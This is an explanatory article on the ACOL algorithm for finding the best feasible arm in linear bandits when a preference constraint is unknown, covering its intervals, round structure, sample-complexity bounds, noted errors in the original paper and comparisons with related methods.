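# Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL): finding the best option when human constraints are unknown

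## What problem does Adaptive Constraint Learning solve?

Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) is an algorithm for finding the best acceptable item in a fixed list, using few trials, when the chooser knows how good each item is but not whether people will accept it. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues presented it in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For a chosen error rate δ, say 5%, ACOL returns the best acceptable item with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of trials it needs matches, up to logarithmic factors, the fewest possible for any method. In the paper's simulations, it needed fewer trials than the other practical methods with the same guarantee.

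### Easy goals and costly limits

Many instructions have a part that is easy to write down and a part that is not. In the slides for their conference talk, Lindner and colleagues use the request "Drive to the grocery store." The goal is to reach the store, which a program can check. The passenger also expects the car to follow the rules of driving, but doesn't mention them. Lindner and colleagues treat the goal as a known reward, a number to maximize, and the unstated expectations as a constraint, a condition that the chosen behaviour has to meet.

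The first example in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) is a cookie manufacturer that wants a recipe with as few calories as possible, but one that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the ingredients, but has to bake the cookies and hold a tasting to learn whether customers like them. The paper points out that a company that measures both for every recipe will pay for tastings of recipes that the calorie count alone would have ruled out.

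The second example is closer to what interests the authors. A car manufacturer has a set of ready-made controllers, programs that steer the car, and wants the one that reaches a destination fastest while still feeling safe and comfortable. Travel time is easy to specify, but perceived safety and comfort may require feedback from drivers and passengers, whose time is expensive. The manufacturer could instead subtract a weighted penalty for discomfort from the reward, but the authors argue that constraints carry over better to new tasks.

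### Arms, trials and noise

The mathematics comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by playing. Each machine is called an arm, and each play is called a trial, or pull. A trial gives a noisy reading, which is the arm's true average plus a random error, so one trial reveals very little about that average. Suppose 4% of all customers dislike a certain cookie, so it meets the 95% standard. In a tasting with 100 people, more than five will still dislike it about one time in five, making it appear to fail the standard.

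With thousands of recipes, tasting each one separately would be impractical. A linear bandit avoids this by assuming that each arm's average outcome is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for all arms. The features form a vector x of d numbers, such as grams of sugar, grams of butter and minutes in the oven. Because the weights are shared, tasting one buttery cookie gives evidence about every buttery cookie. If the measurements had no error, trying d suitably different arms would reveal all d weights, and therefore the average outcome of every arm, however many there are. The linear assumption fails if butter improves a cookie up to a point and then spoils it, unless the designer adds another feature, such as the square of the amount of butter.

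The goal depends on whether results during the trials matter. A website that tests advertisements on real visitors loses money whenever it shows a poor one, so it tries to minimise regret, the total shortfall compared with showing the best advertisement from the start. In best-arm identification, only the final choice counts. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) describes a telecommunications company that uses a trial period to find the best power settings for its base stations. The overall cost during that period is not essential, as long as the company ends up with the best settings. Researchers studying best-arm identification either fix the number of trials and minimise the chance of a wrong answer, or fix the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and minimise the number of trials. ACOL takes the second approach, known as fixed-confidence.

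### The problem stated exactly

Lindner and colleagues call their problem constrained linear best-arm identification, or CBAI. An instance has a finite set of arms, a reward parameter θ, a constraint parameter φ and a threshold τ. Each arm is a vector x of d features, and θ and φ each contain d weights. An arm's reward is θᵀx, the sum of its features weighted by θ, and its constraint value is φᵀx, the same sum weighted by φ. An arm is feasible if φᵀx ≤ τ.

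The learner, meaning the person or program that runs the trials, knows the arms and θ, and so knows the reward of every arm before the first trial. The learner does not know φ. In each trial the learner picks any arm x and observes φᵀx + η, where η is random noise with mean zero whose large values are about as rare as those of a bell curve (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). The task is to find

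x* = the arm with the largest θᵀx among the arms with φᵀx ≤ τ

with probability at least 1 − δ, in as few trials N as possible. An answer can be wrong because the arm is infeasible, or because some other feasible arm has a higher reward. The guarantee covers both errors.

In the cookie example, θᵀx is the negative of the calorie count, φᵀx is the share of customers who dislike the recipe, and τ is 0.05. People usually answer yes or no rather than reporting a share. The definition still applies if all constraint values lie between 0 and 1, with a dislike recorded as 1 and a like as 0. If 4% of customers dislike a recipe, the average answer is 0.04, and each answer equals 0.04 plus an error of either 0.96 or −0.04. The error averages zero and stays within fixed bounds, which is all the theory requires. The same approach works for the controllers, where a person judges whether a drive was acceptable.

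Subtracting a known threshold τ from every constraint value moves the limit to 0, so the value of τ makes no difference. The paper does this throughout. It also allows τ to be unknown, by giving every arm an extra feature that always equals 1 and learning −τ as its weight. This works only if the feedback measures distance from the limit, as when a passenger says that a ride was too rough. No number of measurements of φᵀx alone would show where the limit lies.

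The definition simplifies the problem in two ways. First, it has a single constraint, so an application with several driving rules has to add them up into one score, and good behavior under one rule can offset bad behavior under another. Second, it assumes that at least one arm is feasible. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a related problem without the linear structure and includes "no feasible arm" among the possible answers, an option a real manufacturer might well need.

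### Learning first, recommending second

In ACOL, the learner first runs trials until it knows enough about the constraint to identify the best feasible arm, then recommends that arm. Only the recommended arm has to satisfy the constraint. During the trials, the learner may pick arms that turn out to be infeasible, and often should, because trying an arm just beyond the limit helps show where the limit is.

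For cookies this is acceptable, since the worst result of a bad recipe is a cookie that someone dislikes. For cars it depends on where the trials happen. Lindner and colleagues assume that the manufacturer evaluates controllers in a simulation, where a dangerous manoeuvre hurts nobody. This also requires people to judge a simulated drive as they would a real one, which the mathematics does not address. A passenger who accepts a close pass on a screen may not accept it on a motorway. The 1 − δ guarantee applies to the constraint that the feedback measured, which here is what people accept in simulation.

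The two-phase approach would be reckless in other settings. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gives the example of a power company that manages demand through its prices. The response to each price must stay within the grid's operating limits, even while the company is still learning how customers react. In the example from Shang and colleagues, the telecommunications company must also give its customers a minimum quality of service during the trial period. Gelbart and colleagues give an example from chemistry, where some mixtures of reagents explode. They recommend writing that boundary into the search from the start as a known rule, rather than finding it by experiment. CBAI is therefore suitable only when a trial that violates a constraint is not much worse than any other trial.

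### How it differs from neighbouring problems

A learner could solve CBAI by labelling every arm as feasible or infeasible and then taking the best feasible one, but this wastes trials. Suppose a tasting programme has established that a 110-calorie recipe passes. Every recipe with more calories is now out of the running, whatever customers think of it, so only recipes with fewer calories still need testing. The waste can be large, because the number of trials needed to tell which side of a threshold an arm lies on grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of trials. Cai and Kandasamy make the same point for drug discovery, where a laboratory has to measure potency as well as solubility and toxicity. A laboratory that first settles the feasibility of every compound will run many tests on weak compounds close to a safety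 limit, even though comparing potency would have ruled them out quickly. In CBAI, that comparison takes no trials because the rewards are already known.

When arms share features, the best evidence about one arm often comes from testing another. A recipe with an extreme amount of butter shows the effect of butter more clearly than a moderate one, because the effect is larger and the noise is the same. Testing arms from highest reward to lowest, each until its status is clear, and stopping at the first feasible one can therefore take more trials than necessary. That strategy would be sensible if the arms had nothing in common, since the learner has to rule out every arm that beats the winner anyway.

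Safe exploration is the problem most easily confused with CBAI, because it also combines a linear reward with a linear constraint. Amani and colleagues require every action to satisfy the constraint with high probability, from the first round on, while the learner keeps regret low. Their algorithm starts with random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the unknown weights are, and it enlarges the region as its estimates improve. One unknown vector determines both the loss and the constraint, and the learner observes only the loss. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, come closer to CBAI by giving the constraint its own unknown vector and letting the learner observe a noisy constraint value after each action. In both papers, unlike in CBAI, the reward is unknown.

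Staying safe during every trial also requires stronger assumptions about the options. Both papers assume that the set of options is convex and compact and contains the origin. In effect, the actions form a continuous range that includes a null action certain to be safe, and a learner can move outwards from there in small steps. This is not possible with a list of a dozen finished controllers, where a cautious method may find no further arm that it can certify as safe to try. A method of this type got stuck on most of the test problems of Lindner and colleagues. Shang and colleagues, who combine best-arm identification with safety during the trials, make small steps possible by letting the learner pull an arm at partial strength, like a reduced dose of a drug, but their method needs additional cautious trials to stay safe. ACOL avoids these assumptions because it does not have to stay safe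 during the trials, so its smaller trial counts are not evidence against the safe methods in the settings they were designed for.

Other work also lets the learner violate constraints during trials, but treats the reward as unknown. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022), posted in the same month as the ACOL paper, treats the reward and several constraints as unknown and accepts an answer that falls short of the optimum or exceeds a limit by a small tolerance. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) also leaves both reward and cost to be learned, but fixes the number of trials in advance. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) looks for the best mixture of arms under several unknown linear constraints, and includes the preference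 constraints of Lindner and colleagues among the special cases of its framework. CBAI differs from all three because its reward is known, so the learner can use every trial to learn about the constraint.

Bayesian optimisation, the field the cookie example comes from, usually searches a continuous space of designs and fits flexible statistical models instead of a weighted sum. A common rule scores each candidate by its expected improvement on the best design so far, multiplied by the probability that it is feasible. When calories are known, a recipe that would save 50 calories and has a 40% chance of passing scores 20, while one that would save 15 and has a 90% chance scores 13.5, so the tasters try the first. The score measures how promising a recipe is but ignores how much tasting it would reveal about the others.

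In 2022 Lindner and colleagues described the common methods of this kind as heuristic extensions of unconstrained ones, and contrasted them with the guarantees that linearity makes possible. That description now needs qualifying, because *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved the first convergence rates for the rule just described. Under one standard smoothness assumption, the gap between the best feasible design found after t evaluations and the true optimum shrinks about as fast as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes noiseless evaluations and a feasible design among the initial samples, and a tasting panel does not reliably meet either condition. The manufacturer also cannot determine from a convergence rate when to stop tasting and declare a winner with 95% confidence.

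## How does the algorithm decide what to ask and when to stop?

For each arm, ACOL keeps a range that probably contains the arm's constraint value, and it narrows these ranges as answers come in. It focuses its trials on the arms that could still turn out to be the best feasible one, and it stops when no such arm is left.

### From noisy answers to intervals

The ranges come from least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to scattered points. After t trials, the learner has tried arms x₁, …, x_t and received answers y₁, …, y_t. The estimate φ̂ is the set of weights that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between yᵢ and φ̂ᵀxᵢ. It gives a predicted constraint value φ̂ᵀx for every arm x, including arms the learner hasn't tried.

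Some of these predictions deserve more trust than others, depending on what the learner has measured. The design matrix A, the sum of xxᵀ over the trials so far, records this. Lindner and colleagues place around each prediction the interval

φ̂ᵀx ± √β ‖x‖_{A⁻¹}, where ‖x‖_{A⁻¹} = √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, ‖x‖_{A⁻¹} is the standard error of the prediction, roughly the size of a typical mistake. It is small if the trials have measured the features of x many times, and large if x relies on a feature that few trials included. In the simplest case, each arm has its own feature, and n trials of an arm reduce its standard error to 1/√n.

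The factor √β sets how many standard errors the interval extends on each side. It must be large enough for all the intervals to be right at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner fixes the list of trials before seeing any answers, β = 2 log(|X|/δ) is enough, where |X| is the number of arms and log is the natural logarithm. For 100 arms and δ = 5%, √β is about 3.9.

Anyone implementing the method should take this value from the proofs. The paper's statement of the result wrongly gives β as the square root of 2 log(|X|/δ), and Lindner's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), repeats the error. A program that used the printed formula would take the square root twice and get 1.97 standard errors instead of 3.9. That is suitable for a single arm at the 5% level, but with 100 arms about five intervals would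 miss their true values.

### When an arm drops out

The uncertain set U_t starts with every arm. An arm leaves it when its interval lies wholly above the threshold, which makes it infeasible, or wholly below, which makes it feasible. It also leaves when its reward is lower than that of a known feasible arm. Here is how a cookie programme might stand after some tastings, with a limit of 5% dislikes:

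| Recipe | Calories | Interval for share of dislikes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 7% to 12% | infeasible |
| B | 100 | 3% to 8% | uncertain |
| C | 110 | 1% to 4% | feasible |
| D | 120 | 2% to 9% | worse than C |

The intervals of B and D both contain the limit, but only B can still change the answer. Further tastings will narrow B's interval until it lies entirely above or below 5%. The uncertain set is then empty, and the algorithm returns the known feasible arm with the highest reward, which is B if it passes and C if it doesn't.

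This answer is correct as long as the intervals are correct, whichever arms the learner tried. The choice of trials affects only how long the learner takes to find the answer, and Lindner and colleagues point out that even random trials would lead to the correct arm with high probability.

The rule has two awkward cases. If an arm sits exactly on the limit, its interval will almost certainly always include the limit, so the arm stays in the set and the algorithm runs forever unless a feasible arm with a higher reward removes it. If no arm is feasible, the set empties, but the algorithm has nothing to recommend.

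### Dividing up the trials

An allocation λ sets each arm's share of the trials. Suppose a list contains nine nearly identical butter cookies and one oat cookie, and the model has one feature for each kind. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the target standard error is at most 0.1.

A uniform allocation gives every recipe a tenth of the trials. The oat cookie needs 100 trials, so the total is 1,000, and the butter cookies get far more data than they need. G-allocation, a standard method from the design of experiments, picks the λ that minimises the largest uncertainty over all arms. Here it gives half the trials to butter and half to oat, for a total of 200. ACOL minimises the largest uncertainty over U_t only. If the butter cookies are no longer in U_t, all the trials go to oat, and 100 are enough.

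Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, found the same weakness of G-allocation in the ordinary problem, with an unknown reward and no constraint. In the worst case no method beats G-allocation by more than a constant factor, but on some problems an allocation aimed at the stopping condition is better by an arbitrarily large factor. To meet their stopping condition, the learner compares pairs of arms, because it must determine which of two rewards is higher. In CBAI the learner compares each arm with the threshold, so ACOL can use the uncertainty of single arms.

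ACOL considers uncertainty about only some of the arms, but the learner can try any arm, including an extreme recipe that has already been eliminated. An overview in the paper's appendix lists ACOL as selecting from the uncertain arms, but its allocation formula has no such limit.

Das and Basu use the answers more directly. The ideal allocation depends on the unknown constraints, so their algorithms recompute it at each step from an optimistic estimate of the feasible set, which includes options whose feasibility is still uncertain. One of the two algorithms, LAGEX, is asymptotically optimal as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

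### One round of ACOL

ACOL works in rounds and updates its uncertain set only at the end of each round. An earlier algorithm, XY-adaptive (Soare et al., 2014), also runs in phases and eliminates arms after each one, as *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) describes.

A small problem from the ACOL paper illustrates the steps. It has ten arms, equally spaced from 0 to 1, with one feature each. Both θ and φ equal 1, so the arm at x has reward x and constraint value x. The threshold is 0.25, so the best feasible arm is 2/9. The learner does not know that φ is 1. In this example, δ is 5% and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A round then goes as follows.

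1. The algorithm computes the allocation that minimises the largest uncertainty in U_t, and notes the value it achieves, ρ_t = min over λ of max over U_t of ‖x‖² measured with A_λ⁻¹. With a single feature, one pull of arm x adds x² to A, so all the trials go to x = 1, and ρ₁ = 1.
2. It sets the length of the round to N_t = 2^(2t+3) · log(|X|/δ_t) · (1 + ε) · ρ_t, rounded up, or to the minimum that the rounding procedure needs if that is larger. Each round has its own error allowance, δ_t = δ²/t². In the example N₁ is 266.
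3. A rounding procedure converts the shares into whole numbers of pulls, since nobody can taste a cookie 37.4 times. The ε in the formula allows for the precision this loses. Here only one arm has a share, so nothing needs rounding.
4. The learner makes all N_t pulls.
5. The algorithm computes a new φ̂ and new intervals, and removes arms from the uncertain set.

The length formula makes every interval in the uncertain set at most 2^(−t) wide after round t, so at most 1/2 after the first round, 1/4 after the second, and so on. The proof that ACOL stops in time relies on this. The error allowances are stricter than they need to be, which makes the rounds longer. For δ = 5%, they add up to about 0.4% over all rounds.

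In the example, the first round estimates φ to within 0.25. Suppose the estimate is 0.98, so φ lies between 0.73 and 1.23. Every arm from 4/9 upwards breaks the limit even if φ is 0.73, and the arms 0 and 1/9 satisfy it even if φ is 1.23. It is still uncertain whether 2/9 and 3/9 satisfy the limit.

The second round has 138 trials, compared with the 1,240 it would have had with all ten arms still in question. The remaining arms are small, so their constraint values are less sensitive to errors in φ, which reduces ρ₂ to 1/9. The algorithm still runs every trial on x = 1, although that arm is no longer in question.

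### Why ACOL throws data away

ACOL discards the first 266 answers before the second round. Its narrow intervals are valid only if the noise in the answers did not influence which arms the learner tried, and pooling the rounds would break this condition. For example, a recipe that passes on average might get a harsh first panel and be dropped. Nobody would taste it again, so its low score would stay in the data, while later tastings would correct the score of a recipe that stayed in after a lenient panel. With fresh data in each round, earlier luck can affect which arms the learner tries but not the estimate itself.

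The example shows this drawback. The 138 new answers determine φ only to within 0.37, a wider margin than in the first round, so the second round will probably eliminate nothing. A third round of about 600 trials usually rules out 3/9. Certifying 2/9 then tends to take a fourth round, for a total of roughly 2,100 trials, or even a fifth, for a total of roughly 6,800.

### The greedy version

Lindner and colleagues call the round-based algorithm impractical, for this reason and because it cannot stop mid-round. Their alternative, G-ACOL, keeps all its data. At each step, it pulls the arm in U_t with the largest ‖x‖_{A⁻¹}, updates every interval, and checks whether it can stop.

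This requires intervals that stay valid when earlier answers influence later choices. G-ACOL takes them from a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. The intervals hold at all times simultaneously, for any rule of choosing arms, with

√β = √(d · log((1 + tL²/κ)/δ)) + √κ · S.

Here L is an upper limit on the length of the arm vectors, S is an upper limit on the length of φ, and κ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. (The ACOL paper writes λ for κ, and again prints the right-hand side as β.) The learner needs a value for S, which requires some prior knowledge of how large the unknown weights can be.

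These intervals are wider than ACOL's by a factor of order √d. With 30 features, 30 arms, 10,000 trials, δ = 5% and the three constants set to 1, they extend about 20 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.6 for ACOL's. The number of trials needed for a given precision grows with the square of the width, so these intervals require about 30 times as many.

The same trade-off appears throughout research on linear bandits. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021) notes that adapting the allocation to the answers is necessary for the best performance but adds a factor of √d to the confidence bounds. Better mathematics is unlikely to remove this factor in general. Lattimore proved in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023) that the continuous-time version of the 2011 bounds cannot be improved in general, and his experiments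 suggest the same for separate trials. Narrower intervals may still be possible for a particular way of choosing arms.

### Setting the width by hand

A user can also choose β directly instead of using the formula. Such tuned intervals no longer guarantee a correct answer, but they require far fewer trials, about a hundredfold fewer in the paper's driving simulation. In their tests on artificial problems, Lindner and colleagues set β to 1/4, which they found with little tuning on one family of problems.

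That choice is less risky than it looks, because each interval still extends ten standard errors on either side. Its half-width is 0.5‖x‖_{A⁻¹}, and the noise in those tests had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Both printed formulas for β assume noise of scale 1. A user who knows that the noise is 20 times smaller can shrink the noise term by the same factor and keep the guarantee. Some of the gain from tuning may therefore come from knowing the noise level, which does not reduce reliability.

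On a real problem, the noise level may be unknown, and the user cannot check a tuned width against the right answer, as they could in a simulation. Lindner and colleagues suggest two further shortcuts. The learner can pull a random arm from the uncertain set, which saves computation, or it can stop when the budget runs out and recommend the best arm known to be feasible.

### What it costs to restrict the choice of arms

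Lindner and colleagues designed the ten-arm problem to compare their approach with the safe-exploration methods of Amani, Moradipari and their colleagues. When the reward is known, those methods amount to pulling the highest-reward arm among those known to be feasible, a rule the ACOL paper calls MaxRew-F. MaxRew-F begins with random pulls because no arm is known to be safe at the start. A hybrid, MaxRew-U, pulls the highest-reward arm in the uncertain set. G-ACOL needed fewer trials than both, and MaxRew-F did particularly badly.

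MaxRew-F does poorly because of the x² rule. One pull of x = 1 gives about 20 times as much information about φ as a pull of 2/9, the best feasible arm. And 2/9 is so close to the limit that it is typically the last arm to leave the uncertain set. Until then, the only useful arm MaxRew-F may pull is 1/9, which gives 1/81 as much information as x = 1. (The arm at 0 gives none, because its constraint value is 0 whatever φ is.) With intervals of four standard errors, about what the adaptive formula gives here, certifying 2/9 takes roughly 1,000 pulls of x = 1 or 83,000 pulls of 1/9.

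The result for MaxRew-U is harder to explain. Lindner and colleagues attribute it to a preference for high-reward arms over more informative ones. In this problem, however, reward and information both increase with x, so the uncertain arm with the highest reward is also the most informative. G-ACOL, as its pseudocode defines it, would therefore make the same pulls as MaxRew-U. Both would pull x = 1 about 30 times, until it is no longer uncertain, then move to successively lower values of x and end with about 15,000 pulls of x = 2/9, for a total of about 17,000.

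The paper's prose describes G-ACOL slightly differently, as pulling the arm that most reduces the uncertainty within U_t. A program written that way could keep pulling x = 1 after it had dropped out of U_t, and would finish after about 1,000 trials. If the experiment used such a program, this would explain the reported gap. The plot in Lindner's thesis, with its scale marked at 1,000 and 10,000 trials, is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The version that can pull arms outside U_t seems the better choice for implementing G-ACOL. The guarantee still holds for it because the adaptive intervals are valid for any way of choosing arms.

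## How much feedback does it need?

The number of trials a problem needs depends mainly on how close the arms that matter are to the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the trials any correct method needs for a given problem, and an upper bound on the trials ACOL uses. The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors on the hardest problems, but ACOL can use many times more trials than necessary on easier ones.

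### The fewest trials any method could use

Suppose the true constraint parameter is φ, and another parameter φ′ would produce almost the same feedback but make a different arm the right answer. The learner must collect enough data to tell the two apart before it can answer. The lower bound on the amount of feedback comes from the φ′ that is hardest to distinguish from φ.

The right answer changes only if the best feasible arm x* becomes infeasible or an infeasible arm with a higher reward becomes feasible. Arms with lower rewards than x* make no difference, whether or not they are feasible.

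Let v = φ′ − φ. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, then N trials with allocation λ provide N · vᵀA_λv / 2 units of evidence on average. (The evidence is the logarithm of how much more probable the answers are under φ than under φ′.) A method with an error rate of at most δ under both parameters needs at least log(1/(2.4δ)) units, by a standard result in bandit theory. To bring an arm x to the limit, v must change its constraint value by the whole constraint gap |φᵀx|. The change that does this with the least evidence has vᵀA_λv = (φᵀx)²/‖x‖²_{A_λ⁻¹}. Putting the pieces together gives Theorem 1 of the ACOL paper:

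expected number of trials ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · max over x of ‖x‖²_{A_λ⁻¹} / (φᵀx)²

The maximum covers x* and every arm with at least as high a reward. An arm is expensive if the trials say little about it or if it lies close to the limit. Since the learner can choose λ, the difficulty of a problem is the value under the best allocation:

H_CLB = min over λ of max over x of ‖x‖²_{A_λ⁻¹} / (φᵀx)²

For δ = 5%, the lower bound is 4.24 times H_CLB.

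H_CLB is at most d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the smallest constraint gap of any arm. This follows from a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that some allocation keeps ‖x‖²_{A_λ⁻¹} at or below d for every arm.

An example that is not in the paper shows how much the order of the rewards matters. It has ten arms, each with its own feature, so trying one reveals nothing about the others. Every constraint gap is 0.1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and δ is 5%.

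- If only the arm with the lowest reward is feasible, all ten arms count. Each gets a tenth of the trials, so H_CLB is 10/0.1² = 1,000, and any method needs at least about 4,240 trials.
- If the arm with the highest reward is feasible, only that arm counts. H_CLB is 1/0.1² = 100, and the lower bound is about 424 trials.

The first figure includes the feedback needed to confirm that the last arm is feasible. CBAI assumes that at least one arm is feasible, so a learner could stop after ruling out the other nine. Theorem 1 does not account for this case, in which the true lower bound is about 3,820.

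The example also shows that one detail in the paper's proof is wrong. Lindner and colleagues write that H_CLB reaches its maximum of d/C² when the arms are linearly independent and have equal gaps. Both cases meet that condition, but only the first reaches the maximum, because the best feasible arm must also have the lowest reward.

### What ACOL guarantees

Theorem 2 limits the number of trials N that ACOL needs to return the right arm with probability at least 1 − δ:

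N ≤ 8 log(|X| T²/δ²) · (1 + ε) · (sum over rounds t = 1, …, T of min over λ of max over U_t of ‖x‖²_{A_λ⁻¹}/(φᵀx)²) + T

Here T is log₂(1/C), rounded up, and ε is the rounding allowance from the algorithm. Each term of the sum has the same form as H_CLB, but takes the maximum over the uncertain set U_t instead of the arms that matter.

The proof depends on the widths of the intervals, which are at most 2^(−t) after round t. If an arm is still uncertain, its interval contains the limit. As long as the intervals are correct, it also contains the arm's true constraint value, so the arm's gap is no larger than the width. Once the width falls below C, no arm can remain uncertain. With C = 0.1 this takes at most four rounds, because 2^(−4) is about 0.06. The rounds get longer as the intervals narrow, but the arms that are still uncertain have small gaps, so the length of each round can be written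 in terms of those gaps.

That last step contains a mistake. The proof assumes that every arm in U_t has a gap of at most 2^(−t), but ACOL fixes U_t before it makes the pulls of round t. Those arms have survived only round t − 1, so their gaps can be twice as large. The constant 8 should be 32, and the first round needs the extra assumption that no gap exceeds 1. As a result, the printed bound can fail. If the ten arms had gaps of 0.9, ACOL's first round alone would take about 2,650 trials, while the printed bound is about 820. The correction does not change how the bound depends on d, C or δ.

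The bound also leaves out the minimum round length that the rounding procedure requires. This minimum can grow as a power of d, so Camilleri and colleagues use a different estimator in their own algorithm to avoid rounding.

### What "matches in the worst case" means

Every term of the sum in Theorem 2 is at most d/C², so ACOL needs at most about d/C² trials, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Some problems require d/C² trials, so no method can guarantee much fewer based on d and C alone.

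The factors can still be large. In the first case of the ten-arm example, the lower bound is 4,240 trials, and the corrected theorem allows about 1.4 million. ACOL would take about 295,000 trials if it ran all four rounds in full. A typical run would stop after the third round, at roughly 58,000 trials, or about 14 times the lower bound.

Lindner and colleagues also prove the same worst-case d/C² guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, for G-allocation, which spreads its effort over all arms throughout. ACOL's advantage is on problems where the uncertain set shrinks early.

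U_t may not shrink early enough. In the second case of the example, confirming that the highest-reward arm satisfies the constraint would be enough to identify the best option. But ACOL divides its trials evenly among all ten arms, because it doesn't use reward to choose among the arms in U_t. About four runs in five would take around 60,000 trials, against a lower bound of 424. Running the same three rounds on the top arm alone would take about 6,900 trials.

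Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2 does not match the lower bound on every problem. They explain that a practical algorithm cannot test only the arms that matter, because x* is not known in advance. In this example, though, x* isn't needed. Because the arms share no features, the learner could test them from highest reward to lowest, which would take about as much feedback as ACOL in the first case and about a tenth as much in the second.

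### Tests on artificial problems

To measure what ACOL loses by not knowing φ, Lindner and colleagues compared it with an oracle that knows φ and uses the allocation that achieves H_CLB. The oracle must still gather enough evidence to meet the stopping condition, which takes on the order of H_CLB trials, up to logarithmic factors. Like ACOL, it works in rounds and discards old data, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of arms. ACOL can come close to the oracle and still need far more trials than the lower bound.

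The first family of test problems contains irrelevant dimensions. Two arms share a feature and have constraint values just either side of the limit of 1, such as 0.95 and 1.05, and the feasible one is the right answer. Each of the other arms has its own feature, no reward and a constraint value of 0, far from the limit. Adding more of these arms doesn't change H_CLB, which is 400 when the first two arms are 0.05 from the limit. G-allocation needs more trials as arms are added, because it keeps measuring every feature equally. ACOL soon drops the irrelevant arms, and its trial count, like the oracle's, did not grow with their number.

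For the second family, the researchers drew the arms and θ at random from a unit sphere. They set φ to the difference between the two closest arms, so those two arms fall on opposite sides of the limit. They varied the number of arms while keeping 30 features, and varied the number of features while keeping 30 arms.

The results are medians over 30 random seeds. Every method found the right arm in every run. Among the methods with a guarantee, ACOL came close to the oracle and beat both G-allocation and uniform sampling throughout. It occasionally needed fewer trials than the oracle, which Lindner and colleagues attribute mostly to slightly different round lengths. G-ACOL did worse than ACOL when it used the theoretical intervals, because they are so wide.

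Tuned intervals reduced the number of trials by several orders of magnitude, partly because the noise was so low. For the first family, with gaps of 0.05, the lower bound is about four trials at the actual noise level, 400 times fewer than for noise with a standard deviation of 1. All 30 runs were correct, but this is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

G-ACOL was the most efficient of the tuned methods in the paper's main plots, but these leave out MaxRew-U, which always pulls the highest-reward arm in the uncertain set. The appendix reports that MaxRew-U beat G-ACOL on the unit sphere. The ten-arm example suggests that this is because each arm on the sphere has roughly an even chance of being feasible. On average, only about two arms then have a reward at least as high as the best feasible arm's, so testing the highest rewards first will often end the search quickly. G-ACOL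 did as well or better in all the other environments.

### Later results under other assumptions

Later papers prove bounds for related problems, most of which also treat the reward as unknown. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse of CBAI, where the constraints are known and the rewards are unknown.

| Work | What the learner must find out | What it returns | Guarantee |
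|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | one constraint | best feasible arm | about d/C² trials, up to logarithmic factors |
| Camilleri and colleagues | reward and several constraints | an arm within a tolerance of the optimum and the limits | about d/tolerance² trials, up to logarithmic factors |
| Carlsson and colleagues | reward | best mixture of arms | optimal as δ approaches 0 |
| Das and Basu | reward and several constraints | nearly the best mixture | optimal as δ approaches 0 (LAGEX) |
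| Cai and Kandasamy | reward and several constraints, through separate tests | best feasible arm, or "none" | optimal up to logarithmic factors as δ approaches 0 |
| Bian and Tan | reward and one constraint | best guess after a fixed number of trials | fastest possible decline in error as trials increase |

BESIDE, the algorithm of Camilleri and colleagues, avoids a serious weakness of ACOL by allowing a tolerance. An arm very close to the limit can make d/C² enormous, but it doesn't affect d/tolerance². The answer is weaker, however, because the chosen arm can exceed the limit by up to the tolerance. With a limit of 5% dislikes and a tolerance of one percentage point, the cookie manufacturer might get a recipe that 6% of customers dislike.

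BESIDE also has to divide its effort between measuring single arms to judge their safety and measuring differences between arms to compare their rewards. Camilleri and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed for only one of these tasks can be much slower on some problems. In one simulation with 100 arms, BESIDE needed up to about half as many trials as a method that settled safety first and then compared rewards.

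Their work also suggests caution in reading lower bounds like Theorem 1. Such a bound counts only the trials needed to verify an answer the learner already has, not those needed to find it. In their problem, the learner does not know beforehand whether an arm will be easier to rule out as unsafe or as inferior, so they conjecture that the true minimum number of trials is higher than their own lower bound. They describe their results as the first on best-arm identification in linear bandits with safety constraints. Their paper and the ACOL paper appeared in the same month, and neither cites the other.

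Carlsson and colleagues give the example of finding the tastiest meal plan that meets nutritional requirements. The best plan may combine several dishes, and the requirements can make it easier or harder to find. Das and Basu (AISTATS 2026) extend this approach to unknown constraints. Their second algorithm, LATS, has a weaker guarantee than LAGEX because its bound is larger by a factor that grows when one constraint has much less room to spare than another.

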